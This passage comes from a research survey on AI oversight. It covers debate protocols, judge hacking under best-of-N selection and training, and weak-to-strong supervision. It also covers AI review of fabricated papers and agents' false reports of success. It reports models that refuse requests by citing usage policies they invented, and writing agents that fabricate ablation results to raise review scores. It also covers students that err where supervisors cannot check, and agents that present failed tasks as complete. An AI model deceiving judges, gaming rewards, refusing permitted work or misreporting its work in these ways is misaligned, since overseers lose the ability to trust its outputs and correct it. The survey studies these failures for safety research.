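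The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training compares answers with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but a right answer still receives four times the reward of a wrong one on average. False attacks do little damage to the solver's training as long as they lower the scores of right and wrong answers by a similar proportion. They do more damage if anyone relies on the critic's reports or the judge's verdicts, for instance to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.

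The comparison with Gemini is imperfect. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Each protocol had one run, and the experimenters had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the solver alone. They suggest letting both players make their final statements at the same time, or penalising a critic when the solver exposes a false objection, but had not tried either.

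### Selecting from many samples instead of training

Training runs are expensive and make it hard to vary the pressure on each player separately, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling instead. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every debate with a single word, which the researchers used to get the probability that the judge would accept the solution.

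The whole pool then stands in for policies under different amounts of pressure. Rank the 50 solutions from the lowest score (1) to the highest (50). Best-of-n picks the solution with rank k with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of n random draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. The top solution is picked 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because a lower judge score is better for it. The calculation first averages each solution's score against a critic under a given amount of pressure, then selects among solutions by those averages.

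The 28 questions came from programming problems, abstract grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. The critic was instructed never to concede, so it had to find fault even with correct solutions. Selecting for the judge's approval alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by 20 points but lowered it on the programming problems, so even this mild pressure led to hacking of the judge on those problems. Adding a critique countered the hacking on programs and proofs.

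Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the judge became more likely to accept the chosen solution even though that solution was less likely to be right. On the proofs, giving the solver more tokens to think worked better than spending the same number on debate. Arcadia Alignment suggests that these tasks depend more on long uninterrupted reasoning. The judge also could not run Lean to check whether each step would pass, which may make a confident defence hard to assess.

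One example shows how little the judge may check. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. In the smallest case with two branches, a random walk starts in the middle of three points in a row and must reach both ends. The formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the correct figure as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but it did so because of a false calculation.

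Selecting the strongest critiques worked about as well as using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a fixed critic brought no benefit. The difference may arise because a solver in training has many steps in which to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas a choice among twenty samples gives it little chance to do so. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added little except on programs with rebuttals.

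Best-of-N also can't teach a model a tactic that works on every question, such as the Gemini solver's imaginary endorsements, because it selects an answer to each question separately. A protocol may therefore pass under best-of-N and still fail in training, though one that fails under best-of-N will probably fail in training too.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to resist arguments whose flaw nobody can find, provided that the estimator plays well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for this kind of debate. Small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, played both roles and debated questions about long stories. Larger models judged the final claims, and their judgments served as the ground truth.

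The estimator's penalty for each estimate was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and in a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, its estimates stayed near 50% at every level. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and it often split a claim into parts that had little to do with that claim.

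Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn from the theory's incentives through this kind of training, and their abstract says that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements don't fully support these claims, because the distance between the trained prover and the original model stayed almost flat, which suggests that the prover had hardly learned any strategy, honest or dishonest. Training updated the prover only every fifth round, or about 20 times in 100 rounds. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

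The experiment therefore shows that these models failed to learn the game, not that the game rewards lying. Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws, so they could not test the protection the protocol was designed to provide. They propose first training the estimator on a curated set of claims, then letting the prover compete against it only once its estimates are reliable.

### Judges that reason before they score

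A weak judge might encourage less fabrication if it reasons before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests, which have no answer key. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, set the standard of quality by scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some directly and some after first learning to imitate its reasoning. They then trained other models using the small judges' scores as rewards and had the large model grade the results.

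Models trained with the direct judges followed the usual pattern, getting rising scores from the small judge and falling scores from the large model. Models trained with the reasoning judges earned high scores from both the small judge and the large model. The two kinds of judge had agreed with the large model about equally on a fixed set of answers, so that test had not shown how differently they would work as sources of reward.

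The models got high scores without giving good answers. They had learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy they had made up to fit the request, and then to add an assessment stating that the refusal was appropriate. Nobody had asked them to invent this evidence. The large model accepted it even though the researchers had added a rule and formatting safeguards against attempts to game the score, which they had seen in earlier trials. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a public creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

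The small judge in that run had only 4 billion parameters, yet training against it produced fabrications that deceived much stronger judges. This may be because the reasoning judges had learned to reason like the large model, including its blind spots. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges produced these high-scoring models only when they had access to the large model's reasoning.

This result complicates a plan for tasks without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, held out from training, in place of known answers. If the stronger judge shares the training judge's weaknesses, its scores will rise while the model learns to deceive both.

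### The gap or the judge

Researchers disagree about whether a judge is easy to hack because it is weaker than the policy (the model in training) or because of its own quality, regardless of the policy. According to Kenton and colleagues, the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, in which success depends on the difference between two ratings, is consistent with this. On this view, a judge that is safe today becomes unsafe as the models it supervises improve.

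Weakening the judge can't distinguish these explanations, because it lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap at the same time. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) therefore trained solvers of two sizes against several of the same judges, so that the gap changed while the judge stayed the same. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics. The experiment used eight judges in 12 solver-judge combinations. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and answered yes or no, without reasoning first.

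Wang measures a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The gap is then

log[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − log[a / (1 − a)],

where a is the solver's accuracy before training. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead, so on the gap account hacking should come later and go less deep. One of the comparisons that Wang chose in advance gave the opposite result:

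| | 0.5B solver, 3B judge | 1.5B solver, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Solver's accuracy before training | 33% | 61% |
| Gap | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Steps until the judge was half fooled | 26 | 90 |
| False acceptance rate late in training | 86% | 54% |

A judge is "half fooled" when it accepts half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 3B judge reached that point 3.5 times sooner, although it was further ahead of its solver. In the second comparison chosen in advance, the judge in the pair with the larger gap was also half fooled sooner, after 19 steps rather than 37.

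The results for the smaller solver show how much the judges differed. Its accuracy on new problems was 33% before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | False acceptance rate before | False acceptance rate late in training | Solver's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
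| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false acceptance rates from 47% to 89%. Even the best judge in the table accepted three times as many wrong answers as before.

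Fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes were enough to mislead the judge, without invented sources or quotations. In one, the final step adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Any loss of honesty did not come with much greater skill, because no combination raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points. The same training with correct answers as the reward raised the larger solver's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that solver's progress. The smaller solver showed no clear gain even with correct answers.

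Across the 12 combinations, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Judge quality, as measured by AUC, had the stronger correlation, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. With only two solvers, the two measures are nearly equivalent. The gap is a function of the AUC minus a constant for each solver, so ranking the seven judges in the table by either measure gives the same order. Only comparisons across solvers can show whether AUC or the gap better explains the hacking, and each combination had just two to four runs.

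The two sides also studied different situations. Kenton and colleagues were concerned with a solver that overtakes its judge, whereas in 11 of Wang's 12 combinations the judge was at least as large as the solver. In the twelfth, a 0.6B Qwen3 judge supervised the 1.5B solver, and Wang found no sign that the size gap mattered. But that judge could solve the problems about as well as the solver, and it came from a different model family. The judge in the comparison run already accepted almost every wrong answer, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse.

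Both explanations could therefore be right under different conditions. The judge's quality may determine how much a solver can exploit while the judge is still stronger than the solver, and the gap in ability between them may start to matter once the solver can produce errors the judge can't recognise. Wang's judges also gave verdicts without reasoning, whereas the standard judge in the Gemini experiment worked through each solution. A solver may need different tricks to fool a judge that checks the arithmetic.

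## Weak-to-strong supervision with a deceptive student or a misled labeller

In reinforcement learning, the judge scores every new answer, so a model can discover the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. Weak-to-strong supervision gives the stronger model (the student) fewer chances to do this, because the weaker model writes its labels once and the student then trains on them. But a misled labeller can still pass its errors on to the student.

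The student can also go wrong by itself, if it learns to behave well only on questions where the labeller could tell good behaviour from bad. Giving the labeller better evidence helps against wrong labels but does little about this problem.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

The students that Burns and colleagues trained in 2023 typically closed about half of the gap on language tasks, but results varied widely by task. On chess puzzles, students could close over 40% when the labeller was not much smaller than they were, but almost nothing with the smallest labellers. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, students closed only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to real oversight, because developers use such predictions as rewards.

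A student trained this way copies some of the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Even without this reward, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This may not hold for future models supervised by humans, because training on human text may make them very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas the students in these experiments had never learned to imitate small models.

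AI agents have since done some of this research. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that two people, using a labeller with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, closed 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents then closed 97% in five more days. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production. The agents could test their ideas on an evaluation server, so they may have found methods that suited one dataset.

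### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 answers as right or wrong, 100 for each of ten kinds of question, and makes 100 errors. If the errors are random, about ten labels for each kind are wrong. These wrong labels follow no pattern, so a student fitting a general rule can average them out and answer nearly every new question correctly.

Now suppose all 100 errors concern one kind of question, because the same false evidence misled the labeller each time. The labels are still 90% accurate, but the errors all follow the same wrong rule. A student that learns this rule will get every new question of that kind wrong.

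The false evidence doesn't have to work every time, because the student in the table is assumed to have no knowledge of its own and to adopt the more common verdict for each kind of question.

| Wrong labels among 1,000 | Label accuracy | Student's errors on 1,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100, scattered at random | 90% | About 0 |
| 100, all on one kind | 90% | 100 |
| 60, all on one kind | 94% | 100 |
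| 40, all on one kind | 96% | 0 |

With 60 concentrated errors, the student makes more mistakes than its labeller. A check that cut the false evidence's success rate on that kind of question from 60% to 40% would remove all of the student's mistakes. The harm also depends on what people ask later. If half of all new questions are of the affected kind, the student gets half of its answers wrong.

The table also shows that a more accurate labeller can be a worse teacher, since labels with 94% accuracy do more damage here than labels with 90%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a general version of this result for simple mathematical students, which learn the labeller's errors that they can represent and may filter out the rest. The best choice of labeller therefore also depends on the student.

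Burns and colleagues compared the two patterns with real data. In one experiment, the labeller used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce every mistake and ended up little better than the labeller. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the labeller's, the student did much better than its labels. In other tests, they put the errors on the longest questions, and students learned these errors much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary mistakes.

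Their most extreme test added a sentence to every question that gave the labeller's verdict. The share of the gap closed fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence reward, and from about 80% to 5% with it. Planted evidence that stays attached to an example could have a similar effect. If the labeller accepts every answer with a certain style of citation, the student can predict the label from the citation without assessing the answer.

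Planted evidence is likely to produce errors that cluster on similar questions, because a forgery that works on one tends to work on others like it. For instance, the damaged index of internet standards led Gemini to miss 23 of 24 outdated citations. Unlike random noise, such errors form a pattern that a student can learn.

Several remedies try to identify which labels or answers to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues for learning when to trust the labeller, since students inherit its systematic mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Planted evidence could defeat a confidence filter, because a labeller that has seen a convincing forgery may be very sure of its wrong label, and a student that has learned the false rule may be just as sure. Another option is to stop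 training early, since *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. But the student may already have learned the errors that are easy to learn by then.

### A student that errs where the labeller cannot check

Burns and colleagues assumed that a model that has only been pretrained has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive its supervisor. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, tested what happens when training gives the student a competing goal. They used a weaker model's labels to train students to pick the less harmful of two replies. They also rewarded some students for picking the more harmful reply, and trained others on 4,000 additional examples about helpfulness.

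A competing goal costs the student some answers that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues wanted to know where these losses fall. They count a question as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer at least 75% confidence. The dangerous losses are on questions that the strong model knows and the weak one does not, because there the student could have done better and the supervisor can't notice. Hence their measure:

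- Deception score = losses on questions that only the strong model knows / all losses

With labellers from the GPT-2 family and somewhat larger students, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest labeller. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable labellers. The main conclusions were the same when the students saw only the labeller's choices, not its confidence, and in further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

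Yang and colleagues suggest that strong models perceive what their supervisors don't know and choose to err there. However, the training can produce the same pattern without any such choice. Let *w* be the labeller's confidence in the less harmful reply and *m* the student's. Ordinary training minimises

−*w* ln *m* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *m*),

and the reward for harmful choices adds −0.5 ln(1 − *m*) whenever *m* is below 0.5. In that range, the total is lowest at *m* = *w* / 1.5. If the labeller is 90% sure, this gives 0.6, so training pushes a wrong student back to the right answer. If the labeller is 60% sure, it gives 0.4, and the student can remain wrong. The dividing line is *w* = 0.75, exactly the confidence that Yang and colleagues require before they count a question as known.

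This calculation treats each training example separately and doesn't cover the runs with helpfulness data. In those runs, too, an unsure labeller gives the student a weaker or less consistent training signal against the other goal.

As the capability gap grows, the deception score can rise faster than the share of questions that only the strong model knows, even if the student's behaviour is no more selective. Yang and colleagues found such a rise and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. But suppose the weak model doesn't know half of the questions, and all losses fall at random within that half. If the strong model knows 20% of that half, the questions only it knows make up 10% of the total, and the score is 0.2. If it knows 60%, they make up 30%, and the score is 0.6. The score has risen by 40 percentage points and the share by only 20.

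Giving the student only correct, confident labels did not lower the scores. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models can infer the supervisor's limits in some deeper way. The same result would also occur if the student had no harmlessness training on the omitted questions, because nothing would then oppose the other goal on those questions.

Adding an intermediate model did help. The weak model supervised a medium-sized one, which then supervised Mistral 7B. This consistently lowered the deception score and improved accuracy, probably because the intermediate model knew some answers that the weak one didn't. A substantial share of the losses still fell on questions whose answers only the strong model knew.

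A follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), concentrates on "blind-spot deception", in which the student is confidently wrong and the labeller is unsure. It considers all the student's errors, not just those caused by a competing goal, so it doesn't directly retest the 2024 claim. It also reports a broader measure that includes cases where the labeller is confidently wrong. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 10%. If the labeller gives that answer 50%, the error is a blind spot. If a forgery has persuaded the labeller to give it 5%, only the broader measure counts the error, and that measure doesn't separate the student's own errors from those it learned from the labeller.

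Weak supervisors may also be able to teach honesty. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses a weaker model trained to be honest to guide a stronger student, token by token, through the student's own attempts at a task. It then tests whether the student takes harmful actions, misreports them and maintains the false account when questioned. These tests measure the student's behaviour after training, not whether its false reports could mislead the supervisor during training.

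### Debates that help the labeller

Debate can improve the labels before the student sees them, but it also exposes the labeller to arguments for wrong answers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote arguments for both sides, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model judged whether each proposed answer was right. Another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model was then trained on the labels.

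| Help for the labeller | Label accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge from the larger model | 74.9% | 84.8% |

The debates made the labels less accurate, and the student's accuracy also fell, but by less. One question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. The debater defending it said that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms, which is true by number of atoms but irrelevant. Its opponent correctly said that organic chemistry is the study of compounds containing carbon. The labeller accepted hydrogen, although it had rejected that answer when it saw no debate. Sang and colleagues suggest that the labeller was too small a model to follow the longer text.

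Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got better results by training the labeller to use debates. They had a 14-billion-parameter model argue both sides, then trained 7-billion-parameter labellers on the transcripts with correct labels. The labellers then labelled new examples, and the researchers trained a copy of the larger model on those labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on science questions, two sets of reading questions and judgments of chatbot replies.

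| Method | Science | Reading (BoolQ) | Reading (CosmosQA) | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller without help | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, labeller without help | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, labeller with consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Student, one labeller with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four labellers with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
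| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

On the science questions, the four labellers with debates raised the share of the gap closed from 44% to 76%, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. A single labeller with a debate brought almost no improvement. The results for chatbot replies are not very informative, because even a student trained on correct labels scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

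In both studies, the researchers assigned one debater to defend the wrong answer. Some of the false evidence was plainly invented. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a debater claims that an electromagnet's field is too weak to lift large masses of scrap iron. The opponent only repeats that electromagnets do lift such materials. But neither study trained or selected debaters to deceive the labeller, and neither measured how often a false claim changed a label.

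The consultancy runs come closest to testing planted evidence that nobody opposes. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, yet the students did about as well as those whose labeller had no help. This is limited reassurance, because the labellers had learned from transcripts with correct labels. The consultant's side was random, so the labellers could learn that it was unrelated to the correct answer. A labeller could not prepare this way for a new kind of forgery, or for a task on which nobody knows the correct labels.

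No study has yet combined weak-to-strong training with evidence planted to mislead an unprepared labeller. A direct test would compare students trained on two equally accurate sets of labels, one with errors caused by planted evidence and the other with random errors.

### Weak critics instead of weak labellers

The weaker model may be more useful if it doesn't have to decide what is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model answers a question, the weak model suggests what to reconsider, and the strong model revises its answer. The weak model can help without knowing the solution, for example by pointing out a missing condition.

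Jin and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. For each question, they also reused a single harmful critique, where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Help for the strong model | Graduate-level science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
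| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new critique for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One harmful critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The critiques helped less on single attempts at the science questions, raising accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0%. On instruction following, they raised it from 61.6% to 72.1%. Even harmful critiques improved instruction following, so much of that gain may come from having a chance to revise. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique.

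They then trained strong models to give the improved answers without seeing a critique. To keep misleading critiques out of training, they used only those that led to a correct revised answer and passed a check for relevance and usefulness. Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a smaller pair of models improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, but fell back to 39.3% after ten.

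These critics were weak but not dishonest, and the filter depends on known answers. If a judge had to decide whether the revision was correct, a critique that led to a convincing wrong answer could pass. Even with an answer key, a critique containing an invented fact could pass if the strong model ignored it and answered correctly.

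## AI-assisted review of research, agent work and legal filings

The labellers in these experiments answered questions to which the researchers already had the answers. Outside the laboratory, reviewers often get a finished product, such as a research paper, a software patch or a legal brief, and can't see the data, test results or court decisions behind it. The author is then like a consultant whom the reviewer usually can't question.

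### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested how AI reviewers handle fabricated papers. They had GPT-5 make up data for machine-learning papers without running any experiments, produce figures and tables from the data, and write a complete manuscript around the results. Each paper used one of five strategies for looking convincing, or all five together. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and no access to their comments, so it could not adapt the papers to them.

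Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores. To set acceptance thresholds, they had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A threshold of 7 gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's own 32%. They also used a looser threshold of 6.67. Human reviewers had accepted about half of the real papers that scored at least that high.

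| Method of persuasion | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Show of statistical rigour | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

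Even the least successful fabricated papers did about as well at the stricter threshold as real conference submissions. Some of this may be due to GPT-5's writing rather than the fabrication, because model judges can favour text that resembles their own and the comparison included no honest papers by GPT-5.

The AI reviewers often noticed a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. Most of the concerns came from o3, which still gave acceptance-level scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had doubts about, depending on the method. The model o4-mini did so for 50% to 100%, but it had doubts about fewer than one paper in ten. Brown and colleagues' judges behaved similarly when they stated the right conclusion and then deferred to a supposed expert.

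Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity concern be accepted only if a senior reviewer overrides the concern. This would help, but 67% of the papers with exaggerated gains passed at the stricter threshold and only 39.5% drew a concern. Even if every concern had blocked acceptance, more than a quarter of these papers would still have been accepted.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a paper's expected score lies a distance γ from the threshold, each review has variance σ², and scores run from a to b. Jiang and colleagues prove that the average of M independent reviews lands on the wrong side of the threshold with probability at most

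exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)).

For scores from 1 to 10, with γ = 1 and σ² = 1, this bound is 69% for three reviews and 2% for 30. But the "right" side is only the side where the reviewers' scores fall on average. If reviewers tend to give high scores to a fabricated paper, 30 of them will accept it more reliably than three.

### Asking reviewers to look for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. In the first, the reviewers wrote their usual review, labeled the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, and quoted the lines that led them to that label. In the second, they gave only the label and the quotations.

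| Reviewer | With a review: fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy | Label only: fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8% | 46% | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only o3 with a review did much better than chance. It flagged 81.6% of fabricated papers and 44.9% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 1.8. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, it would flag about 41 of them along with 427 honest papers, and more than nine in ten flags would be false.

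When reviewers were asked for labels, they raised concerns about more papers but also accepted more. The share of papers about which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57% to 86%. Only half of the papers were fabricated, so at least 36 of the 50 real ones must have drawn a concern. Acceptance at the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%, so asking reviewers to look for fabrication did not make their scores stricter. The acceptance figures combine real and fabricated papers, so the extra acceptances may have gone to either.

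These reviewers were models from spring 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a well-made table of invented results can still look exactly like a table of real ones.

### Ablation studies invented on request

AI review can cause fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, searches for an improvement, runs experiments and writes a new paper. An AI reviewer comments on the draft, and a writing agent revises it. A common criticism in such reviews is that the draft has too few ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method at a time to show how much each part contributes. The writing agent often responded to this criticism by inventing some, and the review score went up. Miyai and colleagues don't report by how much.

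They tried two remedies. They told the agent not to invent data or results, even if the feedback called for an experiment it could not do, and they gave it well-organised summaries of the experiments the system had actually run, describing each setting and outcome. The summaries were particularly important because, without enough correct information, the agent tended to invent results despite the ban.

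This makes sense because a ban leaves the agent with a request it can't satisfy honestly, while the reviewer still gives a higher score to a draft that appears to satisfy it. If the agent has the real results, it can often answer the request truthfully. The files matter for the reviewer too, because the AI reviewers had no access to them and never detected an invented ablation study (u = 1 in the earlier Bayesian example).

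The remedies did not end the problem. The team selected three finished papers and compared them with the code and results. Two of the papers described supplementary experiments that had never been run. These experiments appeared in the analysis sections, which readers check less carefully than the main results. An AI reviewer had given other versions of one of the three papers higher scores (6.25 and 6.50, against 6 for the selected version), though those versions contained more invented numbers and claims.

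### Tracing a number to its source

A reviewer with access to the files still has to know what to look for. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 published papers. The benchmark's makers released the agents' working files. Their judge, GPT-6 Astra, could read these files and passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity.

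Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 211 that reported a result, 158 came from the right source and 6 appeared nowhere in the files. The other 47 were in the files but measured something other than what the paper claimed. One paper reported a baseline's fidelity as the proposed method's, and another reported the running time of a program step, 1.57 seconds, as a multiplier in a quantum computation. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that such misattributed numbers make up 81% of all unsupported ones.

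A simple search for the number therefore catches almost nothing. The table compares it with two other checks on the 211 results.

| Check | Unsupported numbers accepted | Supported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears anywhere in the files | 50 of 53 (94%) | 158 of 158 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reads the three best matches | 19 of 53 (36%) | 95% |
| A program compares the wording around the number | 7 of 53 (13%) | 78 of 158 (49%) |

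The program first finds every entry in the files that rounds to the reported number. It then scores how well the words around the number in the paper match the labels of the entry:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both together × words around the number).

Suppose there are nine words around the number and four in the entry's labels. If they share two words, the score is 2 / √(11 × 9) = 0.20, which passes the threshold of 0.12. If they share one, the score is 1 / √(12 × 9) = 0.096, which fails. The program also changes the number slightly in ten ways and requires the real value to score higher than every altered one. This check cut the share of deliberately wrong values the program accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

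When the program certified a number, it was right 92% of the time. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so using it as a veto would reject much sound work. On the 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning, the program and Claude both accepted 52, and 51 of those had the right source.

Nobody had told these agents to deceive, but a deceptive agent could falsify its result files as well as its paper. The check protects against that only if the agent can't edit the record. Even an accurate record can support a worthless result. During the development of Jr. AI Scientist, the coding agent wrote a method for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones that used statistics from each batch of images. Each batch contained only one of the two kinds, so the statistics revealed which kind it was. The files would still have contained the improved score exactly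 as reported.

Judges with access to the same files can also disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 30 of the submissions under the official instructions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Agents that write code or handle customer requests usually finish by summarizing what they did. A false summary may reassure a judge much as false notes reassured Liu and Gao's code auditors.

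*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies "false success", in which an agent presents a failed task as complete. Five judge models had to tell false successes from real ones in simulated customer-service tasks. No combination of judge and prompt reached an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even when the judge saw the full task specification, which contained more information than the agent had.

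In another set of tasks, agents wrote no closing message and marked a task as complete by changing an entry in a database. GPT-4o's AUC on these tasks was at most 0.54, even with a checklist of what to look for. Judges seemed to take a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, whether or not the actions had changed anything.

When judges compared failures that agents had presented as successes with failures that agents had admitted, they rated the honest agent's work as the more likely failure in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. Using such verdicts as rewards would train agents to conceal their failures.

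However, the agent's final message may not be what misleads the judge. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this with software patches that 21 agents had written for real bug reports. Three judges assessed the same patches with the agent's final message, with a placebo text and with neither. No judge accepted incorrect patches measurably more often when it saw the agent's message. The judges could read the patch itself, and the messages were ordinary summaries not written to mislead, so a deliberately false message might have more effect.

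Failed patches often misled the judges even without any message. In Li's main experiment, 35 agents tried to fix 250 issues, and the judges saw each issue and patch but could not run the tests. For the typical agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected more good patches, 22% compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5 mini.

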